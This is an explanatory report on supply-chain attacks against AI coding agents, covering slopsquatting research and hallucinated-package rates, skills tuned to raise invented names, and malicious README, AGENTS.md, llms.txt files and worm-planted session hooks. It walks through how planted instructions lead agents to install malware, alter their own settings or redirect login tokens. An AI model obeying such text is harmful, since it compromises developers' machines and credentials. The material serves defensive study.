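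Package names follow conventions, so a model that has seen thousands of them can easily produce a new one that looks right. For example, react-codeshift combines the names of two real JavaScript tools, react-codemod and jscodeshift. *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026), a Chinese-language article on slopsquatting, reports that coding agents repeatedly wrote react-codeshift into code.

Correct code can also mislead a model. In Python, the name a program imports may differ from the name of the package a developer installs. For example, programs import the image-processing package opencv-python as cv2. Churilov suggests that tutorials and forum posts often use the informal name, and that models from different companies learn the same wrong name from them.

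In *We Have a Package for You!*, the first large study of the problem, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) tested two other explanations for the invented names. Some models confused programming languages, and 8.7% of the invented Python names were real JavaScript packages. Only 0.17% were packages that had disappeared from PyPI.

Models also invent other kinds of facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a mathematical analysis published by OpenAI, derives minimum error rates that apply even to models that reason or search before answering. Searching can make invented package names less common but isn't guaranteed to eliminate them.

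### How slopsquatting differs from typosquatting

In typosquatting, an attacker registers a name that resembles a real package's name and waits for people to mistype the real one. The attacker can guess likely misspellings from a list of popular packages, and a registry can look for the same misspellings. Slopsquatting instead relies on models recommending packages that don't exist. To find useful names, the attacker asks models many programming questions and checks which recommended packages are missing from the registry.

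Many invented names do not closely resemble any real package. Spracklen and colleagues counted the single-character changes separating each invented Python name from the nearest real one. Only 13.4% of the names were one or two changes away, while 48.6% were at least six away. The other 38% were three to five changes away. 張 says that 38% of invented names join two real ones, but the study's 38% figure measures only distance from a real name, not how the model formed the invented one.

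Slopsquatting and typosquatting overlap more in Churilov's newer data. Of the 104 names that all five models invented, 54 differed from a registered package's name by a single change. Tools that detect typosquatting might therefore catch many of the names most useful to a slopsquatter.

The term "slopsquatting" dates from April 2025, when Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation suggested it to Andrew Nesbitt, who writes about package managers. Nesbitt then posted it on the social network Mastodon. "Slop" is slang for low-quality AI output. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) also credits Larson with the word and Nesbitt with spreading it. The security researcher Bar Lanyado had already described the attack in 2023.

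### The first large study

Spracklen and colleagues released their study in June 2024, and it won a Distinguished Paper Award at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested three commercial models from OpenAI and 13 open models, such as CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder. Newer models have since replaced all 16. About half the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

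The models produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Code alone does not reliably show which packages it needs, so the researchers collected package names in three ways:

- They looked for installation commands in the model's answer.
- They showed the model its own code and asked which packages the code required.
- They repeated the original question and asked which packages would help.

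They then compared the names with complete lists of the packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024. Of the 2.23 million packages the models recommended, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. These included 205,474 distinct names. The average rate was at least 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59% for Python.

To test whether the mistakes were predictable, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. Repetition matters because an attacker needs the model to give the same invented name to the next person.

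The test may overstate how often models repeat invented names in ordinary use, because it reused the exact prompt, while real users phrase their questions differently. In the main experiment, the researchers also asked open models for lists of packages at a temperature of 0.01, which leaves almost no randomness in the answer. If they kept this setting for the repeat test, it caused some of the repetition.

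The 16 models also tended to invent different names, and 81% of the distinct names never appeared in more than one model's output. An attacker who studied one model would therefore have learned little about the names the others invented.

Spracklen and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the errors in two of the open models. Retrieval adds the names of relevant real packages to the prompt. Self-refinement asks the model whether each package is valid and makes it try again if not. Fine-tuning trains the model further on answers without invented names. The table shows the share of recommended packages that did not exist:

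| Model | No method | Fine-tuning | Retrieval | Self-refinement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.1% | 2.7% | 12.2% | 13.0% | 2.4% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.3% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 25.5% | 9.3% |

Fine-tuning worked best but made the models worse at programming. On a standard test, DeepSeek Coder solved 25.3% of problems after fine-tuning, down from 51.4%, and CodeLlama solved 16.4%, down from 19.6%. Self-refinement barely helped CodeLlama because the model tended to call almost every package valid.

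### What the 19.7% figure means

Many articles incorrectly say that about a fifth of AI-generated code samples contain an invented package. Blaine's *Slopsquatting* makes this claim in its opening sentence. Endor Labs' *Hallucinated packages how AI invents dependencies attackers exploit* repeats it but also gives the correct version in a table. Hillah and colleagues make a similar mistake by describing the study's rates as shares of Python snippets.

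The 19.7% figure is the share of recommended packages that were invented. The researchers collected an average of almost four package names per code sample, many of them by asking the model follow-up questions. The share of samples with at least one invented name could be higher or lower than 19.7%, depending on whether the invented names were spread across many samples or concentrated in a few.

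The figure also poorly represents the tools most developers used even in 2024, because 13 of the 16 models were open ones with high error rates. Installation commands for nonexistent packages, the most dangerous case, were rarer. The installation commands in GPT-4 Turbo's Python answers contained 1,381 packages, 52 of which did not exist.

Some of the names recorded as invented may be real. Djire and colleagues point out that earlier methods count modules from a language's standard library as invented packages, because these modules come with the language and do not appear in a registry. In their own tests of small models, this mistake raised the apparent rate of invented Python packages by up to 9.4 percentage points. Spracklen and colleagues, on the other hand, considered their rates a lower bound, because attackers might already have registered some of the invented names.

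### Rates in 2026

In April 2026, Churilov ran each of Spracklen and colleagues' prompts once on five newer models, collecting almost 200,000 answers in all. In November, Churilov checked the unknown names against the live registries and excluded standard-library modules and many correct import names.

| Model | Share of named packages that did not exist | Share of answers with such a package |
|---|---|---|
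| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate by one measure and the lowest by the other, partly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, performed about as well as the commercial models, so the large gap between open and commercial models in 2024 has closed at this level. The best commercial models have improved little by this measure, since GPT-4 Turbo's rate was already 3.59%.

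These results replace the rates of 4.62% to 6.10% that 張 and others quote from earlier versions of Churilov's study. Those versions used outdated package lists and treated some correct import statements as errors.

The rate of invented names depends heavily on the question. Across the five models, it was 2.28% for the most popular older Stack Overflow questions and 5.44% for prompts based on recently popular packages. Hillah and colleagues found a rate close to zero when six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved 189 tasks from BigCodeBench, a standard programming test. They call slopsquatting a "tail-risk" problem, meaning it rarely affects ordinary work and mainly arises with unusual requests.

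Small models that run on a developer's own computer show the same pattern. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) wrote 300 prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and gave the model a second attempt if their detector flagged a package. The second attempt also failed for 0% to 10% of prompts on routine tasks and for 40% to 73% of prompts designed to elicit invented names. A larger Llama model failed on about 84% of the prompts that the small one had failed, so retrying with a related model helped little.

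Djire and colleagues put invented package names into the prompts of eight small open models. This raised the error rate by up to 45 percentage points, and the rate in Ruby reached 81% to 95%. A user could accidentally cause the same problem by asking how to use a package that does not exist.

These results don't show how often a current agent would choose an invented package if it searched the registry first. Churilov tested models without registry access and notes that looking up packages could eliminate the errors. The five models are also no longer the strongest available. The rates in the table are therefore reasonable estimates for a model answering from memory in early 2026, but they may be too high for a coding agent with search.

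### Why one repeated name matters more than the overall rate

An attacker does not benefit from every invented name, only from the ones the attacker has registered. For one registered name:

Expected installs = number of requests × chance that the model gives that exact name × chance that the user or agent installs it

The following hypothetical calculation assumes one million requests, one recommended package per request, and a 20% chance that someone installs it. The three cases differ in how often the model invents names and how often it repeats the same one.

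| | Scattered names | One common name | Lower rate, one dominant name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with an invented name | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Registered name's share of the invented names | 1 in 50,000 | 10% | 50% |
| Times the model gives the registered name | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected installs | 0.2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first two models make the same number of mistakes, but the attacker gains almost nothing from the first and 1,000 installs from the second. The third model makes a fifth as many mistakes as the second, but the attacker gains just as much from it because half of its mistakes are the same invented name. A developer who compares models by their overall error rates would miss this.

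Churilov's data suggest that real mistakes are fairly concentrated in a small set of names. The five models invented 2,282 distinct names and mentioned them 6,363 times. The 104 names that all five invented make up less than 5% of the distinct names but 42% of the mentions. They averaged about 26 mentions each, compared with fewer than two for the rest.

If real users asked the same mixture of questions, an average shared name would appear about once in every 7,700 answers, or about 130 times in a million requests. With the same assumed 20% chance, that would lead to 26 installs. This estimate is probably too high, because many of the mentions were import statements, not installation commands. But a shared name also reaches users of several companies' models, and one install on the right machine can give an attacker a publishing token for a popular package.

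The attacker's costs are low. Churilov estimates that a similar survey of five models costs about $1,160, and registering a package is free. However, registries block some names. PyPI's security team reviewed an earlier version of the list, with more than 100 PyPI names, and reported that PyPI's rules left 41 open to registration. Four of the 16 shared npm names are also unavailable because they begin with a prefix owned by an organisation.

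The last factor in the formula, the chance of installation, may be rising. A developer who copies a command can notice an unfamiliar name before running it, but an agent with automatic approval can install the package immediately.

### Skills that raise the rate

An attacker can also make a model invent more package names. Hsu, Yu and colleagues (*Harmless Yet Harmful*, 2026) did this with a skill, a file of instructions that a coding agent loads for a particular kind of task. They started with an ordinary Python skill from a public marketplace. A program then repeatedly rewrote it, tested each version on a model and kept the versions that led the model to invent the most package names. The resulting instructions encouraged the model to be imaginative and thorough, without naming a package or asking for anything harmful.

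Replacing the original skill with the altered one raised the share of answers that contained an invented package from 3.5% to 57.8% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. On another set of prompts, the share rose from 4.5% to 79.0%. For a smaller Qwen model, the share on the first set rose only from 5.2% to 12.3%.

Hsu and colleagues also measured how often complete agents tried to install a package that did not exist:

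| Agent | Original skill | Altered skill | Altered skill written to look natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.3% | 90.8% | 38.1% |
| OpenCode | 1.1% | 60.3% | 28.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 82.3% | 42.5% |

Hsu and colleagues ran their experiments on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B except where they name another model, so these figures do not describe Anthropic's models. The first row shows how the Claude Code program behaved when it ran on a much weaker model. A current model might ignore the encouragement or check the registry.

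The altered skill would also be an awkward way to make money, because the attacker must persuade people to install it and then guess which names the model will invent. An attacker who can already change an agent's instructions could simply name a malicious package in them. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) examines that approach, in which a rule file makes the agent replace a genuine package with one the attacker chose in advance. The advantage of Hsu and colleagues' version is that the skill contains no suspicious package name for a reviewer or scanner to find, and it evaded the scanners they tested.

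### Why checking that a package exists is not enough

Checking that a package exists before installing it does not protect against an invented name that an attacker has already registered. *Package Hallucinations* (2025), a shorter article by Spracklen and colleagues about their study, makes this point and adds that an attacker can create convincing documentation and a matching GitHub project. The check does catch unregistered names. These cannot deliver malware yet, but they could become dangerous if they stayed in a project's list of dependencies and someone registered them later.

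A model can also recommend a package that exists but is the wrong one. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) checked four names that researchers had given as examples of invented packages, and all four were on PyPI. One was tabula, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files, although the right package is tabula-py. The tabula package formats text tables, and its last release was in 2012, long before coding assistants could have recommended it.

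Raj and Sahu found that half of the 179 packages their detector flagged were already on PyPI, and they describe these as squats or low-quality lookalikes. But the detector relies mostly on how many maintainers a package has and whether it links to GitHub, so it can flag a package that is old and neglected but not malicious. Tabula was one of the packages it flagged.

A package's age, number of releases and description are still useful for deciding which packages a person should inspect. Hillah and colleagues' detector uses them to give a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. It raised ten warnings about two registered packages that a simple existence check had missed, but with a probability of only about 30%. The researchers did not determine whether either package was malicious.

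Other defences try to stop the model from writing a wrong name. Djire and colleagues compared seven of them on small models in four programming languages. Retrieval reduced the error rate in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, had the best average balance between fewer errors and useful recommendations. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring the model while it writes the name to eliminate invented packages.

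An attacker can mislead any method that uses a package registry to decide which names are real by registering an invented name. Churilov describes this problem for a training method that teaches models to avoid packages that don't exist. If an attacker had already registered an invented name, the training data would mark it as valid.

### Evidence of real harm

Researchers have shown that people or automated systems will download a package with an invented name. Lanyado noticed that models repeatedly recommended a Python package called huggingface-cli, although the real tool's package has a different name. Lanyado registered a harmless package under the invented name and counted 30,000 downloads in three months, according to a summary of Lanyado's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*.

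That number does not show how many people followed a model's advice. Security scanners and copies of the registry also download packages. A person could also have guessed this name without a model, because the tool's own command was huggingface-cli. Spracklen and colleagues note that Lanyado's package became a dependency of other code, which is better evidence that developers accepted the name.

Invented names also spread through public code. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered one such name, react-codeshift, as an experiment. 張 reports that 237 GitHub repositories automatically downloaded the package within weeks. A repository cannot install anything by itself, so the figure probably counts repositories that mention the package. If so, it shows how widely one mistake can spread but not how many computers would have run an attacker's code.

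Models invent the names of code repositories as well as packages. In July 2026, researchers demonstrated an attack called HalluSquatting, in which an attacker registers a repository under a name that models are likely to invent and puts harmful commands in it. Kovacs (2026), in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, reports that the researchers used it to run code through popular AI assistants. *HalluSquatting*, a French-language report, lists Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude among the vulnerable systems.

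Malicious registrations are harder to find. Twenty-five of the 2,282 names in Churilov's study were registered as packages within about six months. One contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the files in the other 22. Some owners may have been researchers reserving names to protect users, or developers who independently chose the same name.

Churilov's data also include an accidental test of whether attackers use lists of invented names. A list of names that all five models invented was public by mistake from April 30 to November 7, 2026. About 1% of the published names became packages, the same share as for unpublished names, which suggests that nobody registered names from the list in large numbers. But the study was too small to detect a modest effect, and the list's archived copy had only 20 downloads.

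At least 23 other names that the models suggested had previously belonged to malicious packages. This doesn't show that the attackers got the names from a model, and some may have been ordinary typosquats.

News reports often connect malicious packages to hallucination on weaker evidence. Loupia (2026) reports in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* that attackers published nearly 800 malicious npm packages in 48 hours in August 2026. The packages had plausible names and delivered a data-stealing program. But attackers can make up plausible names without a model, so the names alone do not show that this was slopsquatting. 張 also discusses North Korean campaigns that used fake job tests or persuasive documentation to promote malicious packages. Those packages already existed, and the attackers did not depend on a model inventing their names.

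The closest thing to a victim is an engineer at the software company Softjourn who almost installed a malicious package. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) reports that a coding agent recommended a package name it had invented, which an attacker had already registered. The engineer followed a company rule to check such packages by hand, saw that the project was only a few days old and had almost no downloads, and stopped. This is weak evidence because the account is second-hand and lacks both the package's name and a record of what the agent wrote.

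Real cases could be going unnoticed. A registry can count downloads of a malicious package, but it does not record whether a person or a model suggested the package or another package required it. To confirm a case of slopsquatting, investigators would need the victim's conversation with the assistant or the agent's log, along with evidence that the model produced the name before the attacker registered it.

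## What do coding agents check before they install a package?

Two experiments in 2026 found that coding agents usually notice a misspelled package name but often install from sources they have no reason to trust. The agents almost never check the signed records that show where a package came from. In these experiments the agent took the wrong name from the project's own files, unlike in slopsquatting, where the model invents it.

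### Setup instructions with a trap in them

In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) gave agents Python projects with malicious setup instructions. The attacker changes only ordinary project files, such as the list of dependencies or the README, which explains how to install the project. The attacker then relies on the agent to follow these files when a developer asks it to set up the project.

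In June 2026, Bagmar and Saraf tested Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor. They call each of these a harness, a program that connects a language model to the computer and runs the model's commands. Some harnesses can run several models, and the tests covered nine combinations of harness and model. Every agent got the same request, to read the project's files, install the dependencies and confirm that the main module loaded. The request didn't mention security.

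There were several kinds of trap:

- **Wrong names.** Some were plain misspellings. Others changed only a separator, such as azurecore for azure-core.
- **Doubtful sources.** The project told pip, Python's standard installer, to use an extra registry that the attacker controlled. Pip looks in both registries and takes the higher version number, so the attacker can replace a well-known package by offering a "newer" one.
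- **Vulnerable versions.** The dependency list named an old version with a published security flaw.
- **Misleading error messages.** The program failed with an error that recommended installing another package.

An agent passed only if it avoided or reported the trap before running the install command. A later warning did not count, because malicious code can run during installation. The look-alike names were unregistered, so those installs could not succeed, but a real attacker would have registered the names first.

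### Good with names, poor with sources

The main test of names used 40 look-alike package names in 1,080 runs, and the agents passed 92% of the runs. They caught nearly all the plain misspellings. Most failures involved a changed separator or a misspelling with a false explanation in the README.

The agents did much worse with doubtful sources, passing 127 of 360 runs, or 35%. Almost a third of those passes came from one combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. The table shows how many runs each combination passed:

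| Harness and model | Changed separator (of 30) | Misspelling with cover story (of 30) | Familiar package replaced (of 10) | Untrusted registry, local address (of 10) | Untrusted registry, web address (of 10) | Registry hidden in dependency list (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 18 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 23 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
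| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 29 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-codex | 29 | 30 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 30 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 2 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Small differences in the last four columns mean little, because an agent that passes six of ten runs could have a true pass rate from 31% to 83%.

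Bagmar and Saraf suggest that the gap between names and sources comes from training data. Security advisories often list misspelled package names, so models have seen many examples. Companies that keep private packages routinely configure an extra registry, and models have seen few malicious uses of that setting.

No agent refused to install a vulnerable version in any of 270 runs. Opus 4.8 named the flaw after installing the package in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI. The other models did not mention it. A warning after installation is more useful for a vulnerable package than for malware, because an old flaw does no harm until somebody exploits it, and the developer still has time to upgrade.

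Every agent refused to install the package that the error message recommended, and many noticed that the project's documentation never mentioned it. The agents could therefore distrust an instruction, but they were far less suspicious of the README and the dependency list. Their caution about errors also has limits. In the attack Udinmwen described, Claude Code ran harmful code while trying to fix an error.

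Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 also silently installed packages from an untrusted registry in similar tests outside Python, on npm and on Cargo, the package manager for Rust. Opus 4.8 refused before installing only when an npm registry had an outside web address.

### Why the harness changed the result

A model's results could depend on the harness it ran in. Opus 4.8 caught the untrusted local registry in all ten Claude Code runs, but in only nine of 30 Copilot CLI runs in a larger follow-up test with an identical project. Sonnet 4.6 did better in Copilot CLI at catching the registry with a web address, which it caught in every run there and in none in Claude Code.

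In the runs it passed, Opus downloaded the suspicious package without installing it, unpacked it and read the code. Opus refused to continue after finding that the package searched for passwords and keys. Sonnet had access to the same package in the runs it failed, but it followed the README and reported that the setup was complete.

Bagmar and Saraf attribute Claude Code's success to a pause before each command, which gives the model a chance to respond to anything suspicious, and Copilot CLI's success to built-in instructions to treat unfamiliar web addresses with caution. The experiment is better evidence that the harness matters than that these explanations are right. Switching harnesses changed everything about the program at once, and the runs were non-interactive, so no person was there to use the pause.

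### Agents check more when someone asks

The models could often detect the attacks they missed. In a further test, Sonnet installed the malicious package from the local registry in all ten runs. When the user then asked for a quick security review, Sonnet identified the problem every time, but the malicious code had already run.

Instructing agents beforehand works better, provided the instruction names the right danger. Bagmar and Saraf tested increasingly specific instructions on the three Codex models, using the attack that hides a registry in the dependency list. The models never caught the attack with no instruction, but caught it 33% of the time with general advice to be careful and 93% of the time with an explicit rule about package sources. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the same models had caught this attack in nine of 30 runs in the main test without any such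 instruction.

The rule about sources did not help the agents avoid vulnerable versions. A separate instruction to look up known flaws raised Sonnet's successes on one outdated package from two runs in ten to all ten. A developer who relies on instructions therefore has to anticipate each kind of attack, which is why Bagmar and Saraf recommend an automatic check before every install.

The models in these tests are no longer the newest. Opus 4.8's results suggest that stronger models may do better, but it did poorly against the local registry in Copilot CLI, which suggests that a stronger model alone is not enough.

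### Signatures, attestations and lists of components

A project can publish evidence that is quicker to check than its package's code. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) tested whether assistants use this evidence. Before the experiment, Shan deposited a dated plan in a research archive, then made it public when the paper appeared. The plan fixed the main measure and the statistical test, which prevents a researcher from choosing a favourable measure afterwards.

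Shan took six research projects, three from supercomputing and three from quantum computing, and made modified copies of each. Some copies contained one of four trust signals:

- a release signature, which shows who issued a file;
- a provenance attestation;
- a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a piece of software;
- a statement of the project's official channels and identities.

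Other copies had all four, none, or a signature or attestation from the wrong issuer. One group reproduced real contradictions in how the projects describe themselves. The assistant had to install the project, and logs recorded which files it opened and which commands it ran, so the results didn't depend on what the assistant said it had done.

In nine of 1,920 trials (0.5%), the assistant opened a trust signal before it decided whether to install. It then installed the package in six of those trials. The other three ended without an installation because the assistant ran out of turns or produced unreadable output. No assistant ran a command to verify a signature or attestation in any trial, so none could have discovered a wrong issuer.

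The 0.5% figure is a poor guide to the better assistants because 1,200 of the trials used a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which usually finished in two steps and never opened a signal. All nine cases came from Claude Sonnet 5, which still opened a signal in only 2.5% of its 360 trials.

More capable models did no better in a smaller follow-up. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 opened nothing before installing, and Kimi K2.6 opened a signal once. These three models had 194 trials in total, but about half used copies with no signals to find. Fable's true rate of checking before installing could be as high as 7%.

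Half of the main trials used a harness that required approval before each command. This made no visible difference, with three openings in those 960 trials and six in the 960 without approval. A script approved every request, so the experiment did not test what happens when a person reads the request and objects.

### How far the audit applies

Shan's assistants ran in harnesses that Shan built for the study. They had no internet access and installed each project from a local copy. Most install commands failed because the assistant could not download the project's other dependencies. With internet access, an assistant could have checked public signature logs, and it might have behaved differently when installing a popular package by name from a registry.

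The assistants also had less reason to check than they would have with an unfamiliar download, because the user had supplied the project and asked them to install it. Each release signature came in the same copy as the list of the project's keys, so an attacker who controlled the copy could have replaced both.

Outside the experiment, an assistant that looked for these signals would rarely find them in research software. In an earlier survey of 30 supercomputing and quantum projects, Shan found two with signed releases, one with an attestation and none with a bill of materials.

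A malicious package can pass even a careful check. Microsoft's *unpacking asyncapi npm supply chain compromise import time payload delivery* (2026) describes an attacker who stole a privileged token from the AsyncAPI project and added malicious code to its packages. The project's real release workflows then published them with valid provenance signatures, so an agent that verified the signatures would have had no reason to reject the packages.

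### The file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, an attacker tried to exploit a coding agent's trust in written instructions on a real computer. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on October 22, reports that a customer's agent tried to install function-color, a known malicious npm package. Forever Security's software stopped the installation before any code ran.

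The instruction came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. As in the GitInject attacks, the agent mistook the file for the project's own instructions. Nobody knows how the file got there. Researchers at Forever Security demonstrated that a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, but this does not show that the real file arrived that way.

The one known attempt therefore failed, and the evidence that the method works comes from the company's own tests. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that Codex followed the file in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once, on an isolated virtual machine. Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, but the Downloads folder counts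 as trusted once the user has worked there.

The file was long and read like ordinary engineering guidelines. According to the researchers, Codex refuses a short request to install the package. The file also made Codex change its own settings, so later sessions in any project would run the attacker's command.

Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers had to write a different file, which tried to redirect the user's login token to an attacker instead of installing a package. This worked about half the time. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) notes that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents and that all the figures come from the company.

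A check against a malware database would have stopped this installation. *YUL* (2026), a paper on outdated dependencies, explains that some install-time guards run such a check. But the campaign behind function-color had gone unnoticed for about two years, and during that time the check would probably have let the package through.

### Installs from company documentation

Another field test found agents installing unknown packages inside large companies. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, which presents their documentation for AI agents. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes how researchers scanned 6,214 domains and found 120 such files that named packages or web domains nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names and published harmless packages that reported back when they ran.

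Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, says the first report arrived within an hour from a Fortune 500 company and dozens more followed. The packages also recorded which program had started the installation, and these programs included Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

This is better evidence than a download count alone, but it doesn't give a success rate, because an agent that read the same documentation and declined to install the package would have left no trace.

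### Are agents worse than human developers, or only faster?

Neither Shan nor Bagmar and Saraf tested human developers on the same tasks, so comparing agents with developers requires other evidence. The result seems to differ between package names, versions and sources.

Agents may be better than people at spotting misspelled package names. Bagmar and Saraf cite a 2016 experiment by Nikolai Tschacher, who published packages under misspelled names and recorded 45,334 installations in two weeks. This shows that people often fall for misspelled names, which the agents nearly always caught, but it does not give a human error rate because the number of correct installations in the same period is unknown.

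Agents appear somewhat worse than people at choosing safe versions. Singla and colleagues, whom Bagmar and Saraf also cite, studied 117,062 dependency changes in real projects. Pull requests by agents selected a version with a known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for those by people. Some of this difference could arise because agents and people work on different kinds of changes.

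There is no comparable figure for doubtful sources. According to earlier research that Bagmar and Saraf summarise, developers tend to judge a package by its reputation instead of reading its code. They too can overlook a registry hidden in a long dependency list, and few would unpack and inspect a package before installing it, as Opus did.

Automatic approval removes the pause in which a developer might notice a strange web address, so speed matters even if an agent's judgement is no worse than a person's. Bagmar and Saraf base their argument on this lost pause. They do not claim that agents are less careful than people, and they leave a controlled comparison with human developers to future work.

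## How can a project folder, plug-in or skill take control of an assistant?

A coding assistant loads files from the folder it works in, and some of them can make it run commands as soon as a session starts. An attacker who gets such a file into a repository can run code on the computer of anyone who copies the project and opens it. In May and June 2026, a family of worms (malware that spreads by itself) planted these files so that an infection would persist after the package that started it was removed. Plug-ins and skills, which users add to an assistant deliberately, carry a related risk because their contents can change after someone checks them.

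### Files that run commands and files that give instructions

Teams store an assistant's settings in the project's repository so that it works the same way for everyone. These settings can include session hooks, which are commands the assistant runs automatically when it starts work. Developers ordinarily use hooks to set up the environment and check tool versions, among other things, according to *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) by the security company Tenable. A project can also contain tool definitions, which list the MCP servers the assistant should use. Many MCP servers are programs on the developer's computer, so starting one means running a command.

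Rules files contain only text for the model. A malicious one can include an instruction to run a command, but the command won't run unless the model follows the instruction.

| File in the project | Tools that use it | What happens | Can the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session hook | Claude Code, Gemini CLI | The assistant runs a command when a session starts | No |
| Automatic task | VS Code | The editor runs a command when the folder opens | No |
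| Tool definition | Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, Copilot CLI, Amazon Q | The assistant starts an MCP server | No |
| Rules file | Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot | The model reads an instruction | Yes |

A better model helps only against malicious rules files. The newest Claude and GPT models in the GitInject tests resisted these files, but a model cannot stop a session hook, because the hook runs before the model has read anything. Fogel (2026) notes in *Your agents answer to Hades*, an analysis for Pillar Security, that Claude Code runs these hooks when a user starts, resumes or clears a session, and that its usual approval process cannot block them.

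Claude Code also adds a hook's output to the model's input, so a hook can deliver instructions as well as run a command. Fogel considers delivering instructions this way less reliable, because Claude Code labels the added text and the model may report a suspicious instruction to the user.

Instructions can also make an assistant set up commands that run automatically. According to an entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), an attacker's text could make versions of Amazon's assistant Kiro before 0.11 write a VS Code task that the editor would run when someone opened the folder.

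### Why opening a copied project can be enough

*Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) describes an infected repository that was safe to copy, because copying only downloads the files. Opening it was enough to start the attack, even if the developer didn't install a package, run the program or type anything to the assistant.

Reports differ on whether the user gets a warning. Fogel says several of the planted hooks run with no prompt. *Config Files That Run Code*, from the security company SafeDep, says most tools first show a one-time trust prompt, which developers click through without reading. Both could be right if Fogel means prompts for individual commands, since a tool may ask once whether the user trusts the folder and then run every hook in it without asking again.

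Code review often misses these settings files. According to Tenable, most teams treat them as personal preferences and rarely review them like production code. A poisoned settings file also differs from a clean one only in the command it contains. In one attack that SafeDep examined, the malware was a single file of more than four megabytes. GitHub's code search excludes files that large, so a search could find only the small settings files that launched the malware.

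### Mini Shai-Hulud

On May 19, 2026, an attacker used a compromised npm account to publish malicious versions of about 323 packages. The packages carried a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud, which stole credentials during installation and then wrote a session hook for Claude Code and an automatic task for VS Code into the project. In *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents*, an article for the code-checking company Sonar, Carlsen-Phelan calls this the first real supply-chain attack designed to persist through coding-agent sessions.

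The hook and the task each reran the credential stealer whenever the developer opened the project. They also searched the disk for other projects that used Claude Code or VS Code and infected them. Removing the malicious package therefore left the infection in place, and one bad dependency could infect projects that had never used it.

Tenable found that the worm added its hook alongside any existing ones, so the developer's own hooks kept working and nothing seemed broken. For assistants that use rules files, it wrote an instruction to run the malware without telling the user.

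### Miasma and Hades

In June, a variant called Miasma used stolen access to put such files directly into repositories. In mantine-datatable, a component for showing tables on web pages, the attacker's commit added the malware and five files whose only purpose was to start it. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code would start it automatically, Cursor's model would receive an instruction to start it, and npm would run it as part of the project's tests. SafeDep found two more launchers in other repositories, for PHP and Ruby package managers.

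A later variant, Hades, planted hooks or instructions for 14 AI tools and systems. Fogel describes how the worm kept spreading:

1. A developer installs an infected package or opens an infected repository.
2. The malware steals the developer's credentials, including any GitHub token.
3. It uses the token to list every repository that the developer can change, and commits the planted files to them.
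4. A colleague copies one of these repositories and opens it in an AI tool, which runs the malware again.

The registry can interrupt only the part of this process that involves packages. Once the worm is in a company's repositories, it can continue to spread between colleagues after the registry has deleted every malicious version. (In build pipelines, Hades could also publish new packages with valid provenance.)

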